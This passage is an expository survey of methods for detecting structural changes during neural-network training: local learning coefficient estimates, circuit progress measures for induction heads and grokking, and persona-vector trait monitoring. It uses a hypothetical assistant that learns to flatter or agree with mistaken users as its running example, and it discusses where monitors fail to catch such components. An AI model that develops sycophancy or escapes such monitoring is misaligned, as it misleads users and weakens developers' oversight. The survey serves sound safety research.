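Even when two solutions fit the data equally well, the posterior favours the one with the lower LLC, because it has the lower free energy. *Patterning* (2026), a paper on choosing training data to shape a network's structure, uses this principle to explain which of two algorithms the posterior favours. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies it to grokking, where a network first memorises its training examples and only much later finds the general rule behind them. The LLC should fall as the network moves from memorising to the general rule.

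*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the free-energy formula to reinforcement learning, where a component can affect the data it learns from. The extension would at least let the theory cover this more worrying setting. The paper predicts that training progresses from simple policies with high regret (a large shortfall from the best achievable reward) to complex policies with low regret.

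### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can compute the low-loss volume directly in a space of millions of dimensions. Researchers estimate the LLC by disturbing the parameters and measuring how much the loss rises:

estimated λ = nβ (E[L(w)] − L(w*))

E[L(w)] is the average loss over parameter settings drawn from near w*, where the probability of drawing w is proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)|w − w*|²)

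The number β controls how strongly the draws favour a low loss, and γ controls how strongly they stay close to w*. The usual way to make the draws is stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics:

1. Start at the checkpoint's parameters.
2. Take a small gradient step on a random batch of data, with an added pull back towards the starting point.
3. Add a little random noise to every parameter and record the loss.
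4. Repeat this hundreds or thousands of times, from several separate starts, and average the recorded losses.

If nβ is 10,000 and the average recorded loss is 2.505, against 2.500 at the checkpoint, the estimate is 50.

Noise pushes the parameters uphill and the gradient brings them back. In a direction where the loss rises as a square, they balance at an average excess loss of 1/(2nβ), however steep the rise is, because steeper sides keep the draws closer to w*. Multiplying by nβ therefore gives the expected 1/2. In the example of (u + v)², this 1/2 comes from noise in the sum u + v, since noise that raises u and lowers v equally adds no loss.

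These results are open to question because the LLC is strictly defined only at a local minimum of the loss, and researchers apply the estimator throughout training, when the network is probably not at one. They also have no true values against which to check the estimates for large transformers. True values are available for deep linear networks, which are chains of matrix multiplications. Murfet reported in 2024 that the estimates were accurate for such networks with up to 100 million parameters, although he had expected them to fail. He also warned that these networks have less of the relevant freedom than ordinary ones, and said that he trusts changes in the estimate more than its absolute value.

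Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) checked LLC estimates indirectly in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. If a network's parameters can change a lot without raising its loss much, it should tolerate having them stored less precisely. They compressed checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and found that models with larger estimated LLCs were generally harder to compress. When they compressed the models by using fewer bits for each parameter, the relationship was close to linear over much of training. This is decent evidence that the estimates track a real property of the whole model, and monitoring mainly needs changes in the estimates to be accurate. But it doesn't show that a dangerous component would change the estimate noticeably.

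### The stages in two small transformers

In the main experiment, Hoogland and colleagues trained two small transformers and estimated the LLC at checkpoints throughout training. They smoothed the resulting curve, found the points where it briefly levelled off, and treated these plateaus as boundaries between stages. They looked for matching changes in behaviour and structure only after setting these boundaries.

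One of the two was a language model with about 3 million parameters, two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. The study's first version, *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (2024), lists how far the loss and the estimated LLC moved in each stage:

| Training steps | Change in loss | Change in estimated LLC | What formed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Predictions from the current token alone |
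| 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common short sequences, use of token positions |
| 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.6 | Previous-token heads |
| 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.6 | Induction heads |
| 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.8 | No significant change found |

The stage boundaries match a sequence researchers already had reason to expect. Previous-token heads appear before the induction heads that depend on them. When the induction heads form, the model gets better at in-context learning, which means using earlier text more effectively. Repeat runs with different random seeds gave similar boundaries.

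The match in the table is less impressive if the goal is to use LLC changes to detect important developments. The LLC changed about as much in the last stage, where the researchers found nothing significant, as in the stage where the previous-token heads formed, so the size of a change is evidently a poor guide to its importance. The decrease between steps 6,500 and 8,500 is also hard to explain, because the loss fell too, and in the standard account of transitions the LLC rises as the loss falls. Hoogland and colleagues say that a full theory of such decreases is an open problem.

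They also found that the heads that would later form the induction circuit began to read from and write to shared parts of the residual stream during the second stage, before the model's outputs or attention patterns changed measurably. They detected this with a separate score for how strongly pairs of heads interact, applied to heads they already knew would end up in the circuit. The LLC curve had no plateau at that point.

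The other transformer, with about 50,000 parameters, learned a regression task. Each input contained a series of examples (x, y) produced by a hidden linear rule plus noise, and the model had to infer the rule and predict the next y. Over the first 1,000 steps, it learned to guess zero, which is the best guess that ignores the examples. Between steps 1,000 and 40,000, it learned to use the examples.

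Its later training is more interesting for safety. From step 40,000 to step 320,000, the overall loss improved and the model kept getting better on typical inputs, but it got worse on unusually large ones. Over the same period, many weights in its final normalisation layer fell to zero, so that it read its prediction from only a few dimensions of the residual stream, and the estimated LLC dropped markedly. Statistics based on ordinary curvature didn't show the stage boundaries clearly. The researchers conjecture that the zeroed weights explain part of the drop in LLC, since the output no longer depends on many other parameters, but they haven't shown that the same change made the model less robust.

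All of this evidence is correlational, and the researchers chose what to look for after drawing the stage boundaries. If they took enough measurements of behaviour and structure, some would probably change in any given stage. Barez and colleagues similarly describe the wider literature as largely retrospective. They say that researchers match transitions to known events after training, and that nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition before it happens.

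### Refining the measurement to single heads

An LLC for the whole model can miss a change in one small part of it. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) adapted the estimate to a single attention head by disturbing only that head's weights. They adapted it to one kind of text by measuring the loss on that text instead of on the general training data. They could combine the two methods, for instance to measure how tightly computer code constrains a particular head.

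The researchers used the same kind of two-layer model and followed each head's refined LLC through training. The curves started out similar and then separated. A clustering algorithm grouped the curves by shape alone, and its groups matched the types that the researchers had assigned from the heads' behaviour: previous-token heads, current-token heads, induction heads, and a remaining type that mostly memorised multigrams, which are common combinations of three or four tokens, sometimes with gaps between them. In the second layer, the refined LLC was low for heads that followed simple rules such as induction and higher for heads that had memorised more multigrams.

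Two induction heads finished training with nearly equal values on general text, but one had a clearly higher value on code. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head had specialised in patterns common in code. They then ablated each head and examined the predictions that worsened most. For the head with the higher value on code, these predictions involved more punctuation and special characters, as expected.

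The method also led to the discovery of a circuit that nobody had been looking for. Wang and colleagues measured the heads on text generated by a one-layer model, which can predict only the simpler multigrams. From about step 6,500, the heads' values on this text fell relative to their values on ordinary text, including for some first-layer heads where the researchers had not expected it. They followed this up with other techniques and found that heads from both layers work together on more complex multigrams. This result comes closer than any other in this line of work to fulfilling the programme's promise, though the researchers already had a hypothesis about coordination between layers and picked their text to test it.

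A head's refined LLC reflects how much information its weights hold, so a component with growing influence may still score low. The induction heads, which implement a simple rule, scored low even though the model relies on them heavily for repeated text. A component that made an assistant agree with its user might also implement a very simple rule, so ranking components by their LLC could put it near the bottom.

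### Linking components to patterns in the data

Susceptibilities, a newer measurement from the same group, connect a component to the particular predictions it helps with. *Structural Inference* (2025) introduced them for a language model with 3 million parameters. For a component C and a token y that follows a context x, the susceptibility is

χ = −Cov[φ_C(w), ℓ_xy(w) − L(w)]

Researchers draw parameter settings from near the trained ones, as they do for the LLC. For each draw they record φ_C, a quantity tied to the component's own weights, and ℓ_xy − L, the loss on that one token minus the average loss. They then compute the covariance of the two across the draws. Up to a constant factor, this covariance gives how φ_C would change if that token in that context became slightly more common in the data, without retraining the model. Doing this for every attention head gives a list of numbers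 that characterises how the model handles one prediction.

*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) explains why these lists should form meaningful groups. It breaks the training text down mathematically into patterns that make some tokens likely after some contexts. Apart from a constant, the susceptibilities for a token are then a weighted sum of the model's responses to those patterns, with weights that depend only on the text. Two tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons therefore get similar lists, even if the tokens themselves are different. The model's response to a pattern should be close to zero before the model learns it, and should grow as the corresponding structure forms.

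The researchers computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context, using Pythia's 14-million-parameter model, and found 510 clusters. The same symbol often fell into different clusters depending on its function, such as an asterisk used for multiplication or to mark italics. Different words with the same function, such as "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject, fell into the same cluster. A language model wrote the cluster labels and the researchers reviewed them. They also examined 30 randomly chosen clusters closely, and in most of them a single theme described more than 90 per cent of the examples.

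As a check, they compared the clusters with features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8 per cent) had a matching feature. The features came from a larger Pythia model, because none were available for the smaller one, and the two methods divide text differently, so one wouldn't expect a perfect match. Clusters from the small model also remained clustered when the researchers recomputed the susceptibilities in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Searching the larger models directly found fewer clusters, between 241 and 358, possibly because good samples are harder to draw in more dimensions.

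These clusters describe a finished model. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) had already used susceptibilities to track a model with 16 attention heads during training, and Gordon and colleagues cite its finding that the responses to patterns such as induction start small and then grow quickly. A rising response to one pattern is a more useful warning than a change in a single overall number, because it comes with readable examples. The patterns found so far are mostly grammar, punctuation, mathematics and code. Nobody has shown that a disposition such as flattery would form a cluster, and it could do so only if the sampled text contained enough cases where flattery affects the next token.

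### How common transitions are

The most common doubt about the programme is that large language models may have few transitions to detect. Their loss falls smoothly, and the clearest examples of abrupt learning come mainly from small models or artificial tasks.

Murfet answered on AXRP that transitions affecting a whole large model are probably rare, but that local ones may not be. A large model learns many unrelated things at once. While one circuit is stuck on a plateau, another part of the model may be steadily memorising the names of presidents, so the overall loss curve can't level off. He mentioned preliminary results for GPT-2 Small, with 160 million parameters, in which the stages looked much like those of the 3-million-parameter model, but said he did not know whether phases and transitions matter in very large models. Wang, Yang and colleagues found stepwise drops in the loss on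 individual tokens in larger models, which fits his suggestion that transitions can be local.

The answer is plausible, but it weakens the programme's main selling point. If the transitions that matter are local, developers need the refined measurements and must choose which components to disturb and which text to use. They could try every head but not every kind of text, and choosing the right kind requires some idea of what might be forming, which is part of the knowledge a general detector was supposed to make unnecessary.

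Another objection is that people use "phase transition" too loosely. An S-shaped loss curve may look like a transition without being one in the physicist's sense. For example, the two-weight path from the growth equation moves smoothly throughout towards a single target strength. In an online comment, Murfet accepts the distinction. The Bayesian transitions are first-order in the physical sense, with probability jumping between separate regions, as in the example of solutions A and B, but the transitions seen in training are not. He links the two through critical points of the loss, where the slope is zero. A training run can linger near one critical point and then move quickly towards another, and the Bayesian posterior can jump between regions around the same points.

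The two-weight path starts close to a critical point, at zero strength, so it fits this looser description. Which word is right hardly matters to a developer who wants an alarm, as long as the change shows up in the measurement. It matters more to anyone relying on the theory, because the free-energy argument for sudden jumps applies to the Bayesian kind.

### Bayesian theory and real training

The theory differs from real training in more than terminology. It describes a Bayesian learner, which keeps a distribution over all parameter settings and updates it as it sees more examples. A training run has only one set of parameters at a time and changes it in small steps, moving only downhill or as far as its noise can carry it. In the free-energy example, B becomes favored over A at 91,400 examples regardless of what lies between them, but a real run that had settled near A might never reach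 B. The number of examples n also does not correspond exactly to the number of training steps, and Murfet concedes that going from one to the other has no rigorous justification yet.

There is some evidence that Bayesian learning and gradient descent are related. Hoogland and colleagues cite an earlier study of small autoencoders (networks that learn to reproduce their input from a compressed version), in which both moved rapidly between ways of encoding the data, with sudden changes in the estimated LLC. *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2026) models the long-run behaviour of gradient descent as diffusion through a porous material. It shows that, with reasonable settings, the distribution gradient descent settles into locally, if there is one, is effectively a tempered Bayesian posterior, meaning one in which the data count for more or less than usual. This result covers the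 late stage of plain gradient descent, whereas monitoring has to work in the middle of a run, and large language models are normally trained with Adam or a similar optimizer.

Joar Skalse, in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, goes further and argues that the theory doesn't explain why neural networks generalise to new data. Even if he is right, the LLC could still detect changes reliably, but there would be less reason to trust it on unfamiliar components. The experiments show that it responded to induction heads and a few other known structures. We would need either many more such experiments or a theory that does apply to training before expecting it to respond to a kind of component that nobody has studied.

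### What a change in the LLC leaves open

Even a perfect LLC estimate would not identify what had formed. Hoogland and colleagues note that researchers still have to interpret a change after the LLC has revealed it. Refined LLCs narrow the search to a head, and susceptibilities can narrow it to a kind of text. Ji and colleagues compared geometry with a circuit they had identified independently in the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, and found that the two changed together mostly as part of a trend across the whole model. They also note that researchers can't tell from geometry alone which computation has changed.

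The LLC can also miss a change in a path's influence. In the earlier two-weight example, the loss is ½(s − w₁w₂)². For any target strength s above zero, the solutions form a curve in the plane of the two weights, and the loss rises quadratically on either side of it, so the LLC is 1/2. If flawed ratings raise the target for the assistant's agreement from 0.4 to 1, the path becomes two and a half times as strong, but the exact LLC stays the same. An actual estimate might rise slightly, because a direction contributes its full 1/2 only where the loss is steep enough to outweigh the pull towards w*.

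A real component has far more than two weights, and it might incorporate new ones as it grows, which would raise the LLC. But the example shows that a component can gain influence without further constraining the parameters. The LLC is suited to detecting that a component has formed, but researchers have to measure the component's effect on the outputs to find out whether it keeps growing.

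## The view that identified circuits can be measured at every checkpoint

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a network, start with a known behaviour instead of an unexplained change in the LLC. They work out which components produce the behaviour and how, then use that explanation to define a progress measure they can compute at every checkpoint. A rising curve is then fairly easy to interpret, because it tracks a mechanism they already understand.

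Most of the groundwork dates from 2022 to 2024 and used small models. It focused mainly on two mechanisms, the induction head and a method of adding numbers by rotating around a circle. Work since 2025 has looked more at how mechanisms compete and has followed circuits in larger language models.

### In-context learning and induction heads

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th, averaged over many texts. Both losses depend on the model's general competence, so the difference mostly reflects what the model gains from the extra context. If the loss is 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, the gain is 0.4 nats (the unit of loss when it uses natural logarithms). The model then typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th.

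In models with more than one layer, the gain was below 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion tokens into training. It reached roughly 0.4 by about 5 billion tokens and stayed there for the rest of training, with little difference between small and large models. For the large models, this rise took only 1 or 2 per cent of the run. The researchers also scored every attention head on repeated random tokens by how strongly it attended to the token that induction would pick out. Heads with high scores appeared during the same period as the rise.

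Individual predictions changed as we would expect if induction heads were responsible. On the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter novel, the models got better at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. They got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley" both times before.

Olsson and colleagues were cautious about drawing conclusions from this coincidence in timing, because they had only 15 checkpoints for the large models and some other change could have produced both results. For instance, the models might have first learned to pass information between layers at that point, which would make induction heads and much else possible.

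They therefore changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. An attention head decides where to look by comparing a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position. For induction, the key at "Okafor" has to carry information about the "Marta" before it, and normally an earlier layer has to put that information there. In the "smeared key" design, each head can mix the key at position j with the key just before it:

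new keyⱼ = σ(α) keyⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) keyⱼ₋₁

Training sets α separately for each head, and σ(α) always lies between 0 and 1. With this change, one-layer models acquired the in-context learning they otherwise lack, and deeper models acquired it earlier. This is much better evidence than the matching timing, because altering the conditions for the circuit changed whether or when the ability appeared.

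"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also reports ablations in small models after training. In those without MLPs, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. The paper has no ablations for its largest models, where the evidence is mostly correlational. It also notes that a steady gain of 0.4 nats doesn't prove that the same mechanism produces it throughout training. This concern is realistic, because the heads in Pythia's agreement circuit changed while accuracy barely moved.

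### Gradual parts behind a sudden jump

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) found in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* that a sudden jump in accuracy doesn't always come from a component that appeared suddenly. They showed a two-layer transformer two labelled images of handwritten characters, then a third image that matched one of them. The labels changed at random from one example to the next, so the model could only find the right one by reading it from the context. For a while, the model split its guesses between the two labels in the context and was right half the time. Then its accuracy jumped, eventually reaching 99.99 per cent.

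All eight heads in the second layer became induction heads to some degree. When Singh and colleagues removed them one at a time, only the loss of the strongest visibly lowered accuracy, by about one percentage point. The strongest head alone still gave about 98 per cent accuracy, and so did the other seven together. Someone who only ablated single heads would have concluded that seven of the eight did nothing. Singh and colleagues recommend also testing each head with the others switched off, which reveals contributions that redundancy hides.

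To explain the jump, they held chosen activations fixed during training, a technique they call clamping, and watched how the rest of the circuit developed. They identified three subcircuits that each evolved smoothly. One copies the label from the context to the output, a step that earlier work tended to treat as easy. The jump seems to come from how the three interact.

To see roughly how this can happen, suppose the circuit's effect is the product of three parts that each grow steadily from 0 to 1. When all three are at 0.5, the effect is 0.125. At 0.8 it is 0.51, so nearly half of it arrives during the last fifth of the growth. Barez and colleagues describe the same experiment a little differently, saying that many heads each developed gradually and their contributions added up. On either account, a developer could see a sharp change in behaviour without finding a sharp change in any component.

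The experiment also bears on the rich-get-richer theory, in which one head grows to full size while the others stay near zero. Singh and colleagues trained the model with only one second-layer head active at a time. Every head could learn the task alone, though later than the full set did. The fastest learner was also the head that became strongest in the full model, which fits the theory. Contrary to the theory, however, the other heads didn't stay small in the full model. The second head to emerge there was one of the slower learners on its own, and the researchers suggest that the first head may have helped it develop.

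*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) has since studied an even simpler case, a minimal transformer with 19 numbers, three of which form the induction head. The growth of these three drives the drop in loss. When the researchers allowed only those three to change, the head emerged in much the same way and slightly faster, so none of the other 16 had been helping. The attribution is very clear, but the model is far simpler than any that people use.

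Something similar happens with grammar, where the internal structure can form before test performance improves. According to Barez and colleagues, *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) reports that attention heads in a masked language model, which fills in hidden words, began to follow syntactic relations between words during a sharp drop in the loss. The model's score on a grammar benchmark improved only afterwards. Suppressing the attention structure delayed the improvement, so the structure probably contributed to it. A measure of syntactic attention would have shown a change before the grammar test did.

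### A circuit that grew before the test results improved

Researchers can follow a circuit most closely when they understand it almost completely. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reached that level of understanding for a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113, giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. In a typical case of grokking, the network soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the rest until around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), when its accuracy on unseen pairs rose sharply.

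The network had learned to turn addition into rotation:

1. It represents each number as an angle, w = 2πk/113 times the number, by storing the sine and cosine of that angle. The whole number k is called the frequency.
2. The attention heads and MLP combine the two angles using standard identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb).
3. The output gives each candidate answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)). This is largest when c is the correct remainder, because the leftover angle is then a whole number of turns.

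The network used five frequencies at once: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With only one, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the correct one. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. If all five frequencies count equally, the same wrong answer scores about 1.4, and the correct answer scores 5.

Ablation supported this account. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss substantially, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70 per cent. Nanda and colleagues then turned these ablations into two progress measures. *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the part of the output that uses the five frequencies is kept, and it falls as the circuit becomes able to do the task. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs when only that part is removed, and it rises as the network comes to depend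 on the circuit. Excluded loss is therefore close to the earlier definition of influence, applied to a whole circuit.

| Epochs | Ordinary training and test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Training loss falls, test loss stays high | Stays high | Falls |
| 1,400–9,400 | Both stay flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| 9,400–14,000 | Test loss suddenly drops | Keeps falling | Levels off |

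In the first phase, the network memorised its training pairs. In the second, it built the rotation circuit and gradually switched to using it on those pairs, although the ordinary losses did not change. The test loss dropped only in the third phase, as weight decay removed what was left of the memorised answers. Weight decay, a common practice, adds a penalty for large parameters to the loss.

For about 8,000 epochs, a mechanism was gaining influence while the usual tests showed no sign of it. This mechanism was desirable, but an undesirable one with the same effect on the answers would have produced the same test results. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis took a great deal of manual work, that the measures apply only to small networks doing this task, and that researchers couldn't have used them to predict when the jump would come.

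### Why one circuit replaces another

The memorised answers were already correct on every training pair, so it isn't obvious why training replaced them. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that the general circuit was cheaper. Their loss has two parts:

total loss = prediction loss + (α/2) × (size of the parameters)²

Once a network answers every training example correctly, it can still lower the prediction loss by becoming more confident. That takes larger parameters, which the penalty on parameter size discourages. A circuit is more efficient if it produces the same confidence from smaller parameters, so training should make the network rely more on it.

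Which circuit is more efficient depends on the amount of data, because a memorising circuit has to store each new example, while a general rule already covers it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rule always needs parameters of size 10 to reach some level of confidence, while memorising needs size 6 for 500 examples, 10 for 1,500 and 15 for 3,000. Half the squared size is then always 50 for the rule, and 18, 50 and about 113 for memorising. Memorising is more efficient below 1,500 examples, and the rule is more efficient above that. Varma and colleagues call this crossover the critical dataset size.

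Grokking also requires the general circuit to be learned more slowly than the memorising one, or the network would never rely on memorising first. In a simple simulation, Varma and colleagues made each circuit's strength the product of two weights, as in the growth equation for a two-weight path, and delayed the general circuit by starting one of its weights close to zero. This produced the late drop in test loss seen in grokking. There was no delay when both circuits learned at the same speed, and the general circuit never grew when it was less efficient than the memorising one.

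The theory predicts that a network that has already grokked will go back to memorising if training continues on a small enough part of the same data. Varma and colleagues called this reversal ungrokking and tested for it on modular addition. Accuracy on unseen pairs fell from 100 per cent to nearly zero once the subset was below a fairly sharp threshold. As predicted, the final accuracy didn't depend on the strength of the weight decay. They repeated the result on several other tasks.

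Ungrokking is probably the most useful of these results for anyone worried about unwanted components. The researchers removed training examples and added none, and the general circuit still gave the correct answer for every remaining example. A worse circuit replaced it only because the smaller dataset had made that circuit more efficient.

They also looked for semi-grokking, in which the two circuits are about equally efficient and neither dominates. The theory allows this but doesn't require it. They trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, and at least six finished with clearly middling accuracy on unseen pairs, including one that reached 83 per cent. That is a small share, but they had expected an even balance to be hard to produce because efficiency varies with the random starting point. They suspect that many of these networks would have grokked fully with more training.

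Weight decay adds something that was missing from the earlier account of what stops growth. With the penalty included, the equation for a path with two equal weights becomes

da/dt = 2a(s − a − α)

The path now settles at s − α instead of s, and it decays to zero if s is smaller than α. Weight decay therefore removes components that contribute too little to the loss, however strong they once were. It doesn't help much with a component that the loss rewards for the wrong reasons. If flawed ratings favour a strength of 1 for the assistant's agreement and α is 0.1, the agreement settles at 0.9, still far above the helpful level of 0.4. Weight decay might even make things worse if agreeing with the user takes smaller parameters than checking whether the user is right.

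It is unclear how far any of this applies to large language models. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that grokking sometimes happens without weight decay, usually more slowly, and suspect that gradient descent has some other built-in preference for efficient circuits. Their explanation also assumes two groups of circuits, one learned quickly but inefficient and the other learned slowly but efficient, with none in between. A language model uses many circuits that make different contributions, and it often sees each text only a few times. Barez and colleagues say current studies haven't shown that the quantitative conclusions carry over to large-scale pretraining.

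### Rivals that share parts

Competition can be less clear-cut than it is in grokking. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) returned to the task with characters and labels, but gave each of 12,800 kinds of character a permanent label. The context still always included a matching character with its label, so the model could either read the label from the context or remember it.

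Both methods give the same answers on such data, so the researchers built a test on which they disagree. If character X always has label 24 in training and Y has label 25, the test swaps the labels in the context and then presents X. A model that uses the context outputs 25, and one that uses the labels it learned in training outputs 24.

The model first learned to read from the context. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, it could both read from the context and use its memory, with memory increasingly dominating. The final method was a hybrid in which the model used its memory only to choose among labels present in the context.

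The induction heads in the second layer stayed almost the same through this change, while the heads in the first layer stopped attending to the previous token and began attending to their own position. Singh and colleagues confirmed this by swapping weights between checkpoints. When they put the final second layer into earlier checkpoints, the behaviour barely changed, except during the initial plateau. When they kept the first layer from one checkpoint and took the second from later ones, the behaviour stopped changing.

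The two methods also helped each other. When the researchers trained a new model on data that only context-reading could solve, it got stuck on a long plateau. It learned quickly once they gave it the finished second layer from the original run, even though that layer had ended up being used by the other method. In a stricter test, they took second layers from a run in which context-reading could not work. Layers saved after roughly 10 million to 32 million sequences let a new model learn context-reading, but earlier and later ones didn't. So context-reading emerged partly because the parts that formed for the method that later replaced it were useful to both.

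They condensed this into a model with four vectors, a, b, c and d:

L = (E₁ + μ) × E₂ + α‖a‖²‖d‖²

E₁ is the error of context-reading, which uses a, b and c, and E₂ is the error of remembering, which uses d, b and c. The shared vectors b and c represent the second layer. The last term penalizes keeping both a and d, so they compete. Context-reading is faster to learn because a has 20 entries and d has 160. When E₁ reaches zero, the product is still μE₂, so training keeps reducing E₂. As d grows, the last term pushes a back towards zero.

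If μ were zero, context-reading would win permanently. Singh and colleagues reasoned that μ reflects a real disadvantage of context-reading, which has to match two different drawings of the same character. They therefore changed the data to make the two drawings identical, and context-reading persisted. The same change worked in a 12-layer model, although context-reading fades so slowly at that size that it hadn't fully disappeared in the ordinary run either.

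The choice of test inputs is crucial for monitoring. On ordinary training sequences, the second-layer heads attend to the correct label under both methods, so a score based on that attention would stay high through the switch between them, whereas the score reverses on the swapped labels. Similarly, a developer who wanted to know whether an assistant checks facts or simply agrees with its user would need questions on which the user is wrong.

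### Following circuits in larger models

Since 2025, researchers have applied the approach to models trained on ordinary text, as in the subject–verb agreement study of the one-billion-parameter Pythia model. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes other work on knowledge circuits, the components that retrieve a fact. When a language model trains on new facts, it first forms a rough, inefficient circuit whose layout changes quickly. The layout then settles, and further training mostly improves how the circuit works. Facts related to those the model has already learned fit into circuits more efficiently than completely new ones.

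That last finding resembles a harmless form of self-reinforcement, since existing structure makes it easier to add more. The two phases also suggest that a single measure may not be enough. A measure of the circuit's layout would stop changing while its performance was still improving, so a developer watching only the layout could wrongly conclude that the circuit had stopped developing.

Some of the manual work is also becoming easier to automate. In circuit probing, a method Kendiukhov describes, researchers propose a quantity that the model might compute internally, and an optimisation procedure searches for the smallest set of weights that computes it. Researchers still have to come up with the quantity themselves.

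### Circuits that nobody has described

The main weakness of the approach is that a measure built for one circuit can't be expected to reveal a different one. Nanda and colleagues' measures depend on five frequencies found in the finished network. Networks that start from different random parameters can learn different frequencies, so even a second run on the same task may need a new analysis. Barez and colleagues note that researchers usually derive progress measures from a completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints.

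This weakness matters less for circuits that recur across models. The test for induction heads uses only repeated random tokens, and Olsson and colleagues could apply it to dozens of models without analysing each one from scratch. If researchers found an unwanted circuit in one model, or trained a small model to contain one, they could look for it during the next training run. It would be harder to know whether the circuit takes the same form in a larger model trained on different data.

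A more general measure may need less prior knowledge, but it can also react later. Nanda and colleagues tested a score on the addition network that measures how unevenly the weights are spread over all the frequencies. Using it requires knowing that a few frequencies will matter, but not which ones. The score rose sharply in the last phase of training, at about the same time as the test results improved, whereas the two specific measures had been changing since epoch 1,400. This is only one network, and even the general score depends on frequencies being the right thing to measure.

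Excluded loss seems a more promising way to notice unknown mechanisms. It fell along with the training loss during the first 1,400 epochs, so something other than the rotation circuit must have been improving the network's performance on its training pairs. The researchers could see the effect of memorisation without knowing how it worked, although they did assume that removing five frequencies would leave it mostly intact.

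In principle, developers could do the same with a language model by removing every circuit they understand and measuring how well the model still performs a task. If the remainder became more important over training, some unidentified part would be gaining influence. But the circuits that researchers understand in a large language model account for much less of its output than the five frequencies did in the addition network, where they explained 95 per cent of the variation. One new component would therefore be hard to notice in the large remainder. Removing many circuits at once would also push the model into states it never encounters in normal use.

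Other methods can narrow the search before anyone understands a circuit. Barez and colleagues mention fitting a statistical model to ordinary training metrics to divide the run into phases. They also cite Kangaslahti and colleagues' method of grouping examples whose losses change together. If one group consisted of questions on which an assistant had begun to agree with mistaken users, researchers would know which behaviour to explain and which period of training to examine. They could then compare checkpoints from before and after the change to find the responsible components, and build a measure to track them for the rest of the run.

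## The view that traits are easier to monitor than circuits

In trait monitoring, researchers choose some dispositions in advance, find a direction in the model's activations for each one, and measure at every checkpoint how far the model has moved along it. If a developer fears that an assistant is learning to agree with mistaken users, for example, it could be enough to notice that the model's activations are shifting the way they do when someone instructs it to flatter people. The developer may not need to know which attention heads are responsible.

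Monitoring traits takes much less understanding than using a progress measure, and it tracks something closer to what developers worry about. The growth of an induction head is neither good nor bad in itself, whereas a shift towards dishonesty is bad whatever causes it. Nearly all the evidence comes from finetuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller, more specialised dataset.

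### From contrasting prompts to a number

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the method, a persona vector is the difference between a model's average activations when it displays a trait and when it doesn't, and the procedure needs only a plain description of the trait to start from. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, use a close relative of it:

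1. For each trait, they write five system prompts (standing instructions that come before a conversation) that express the trait and five that contradict it. For harmlessness, one prompt tells the model to refuse requests that could cause harm, and an opposing one tells it to help regardless.
2. They combine every prompt with the same 30 questions, which gives 150 inputs on each side, and record the activations at the last token of each input in one chosen layer.
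3. They average each side, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length one:

d = (h₊ − h₋) / |h₊ − h₋|

The questions are the same on both sides, so their content should mostly cancel out and leave the effect of the instructions.

To measure checkpoint k, they run 115 neutral prompts through the model, average the activations to get hₖ, and compare this with the average h₀ from before finetuning:

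drift along d = (hₖ − h₀) · d

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If h₊ is (4, 3) and h₋ is (1, −1), the difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives d = (0.6, 0.8). If a model's activation starts at (2, 1) and later reaches (1, 0.5), its projection onto d falls from 2.0 to 1.0, a drift of −1.0. If d stands for honesty, the model's activations now look less like those of a model told to be honest.

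Nghiem and colleagues chose the layer by adding each direction to the activations while the model was writing, called steering, and checking whether the text showed more of the trait and stayed coherent. They then kept the directions fixed throughout finetuning, which assumes that a direction's meaning doesn't change. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) offers some support for this assumption. In the open model OLMo-3-7B, persona vectors formed gradually and then stabilised, and vectors taken from early in pretraining could still steer the finished assistant.

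### Emergent misalignment

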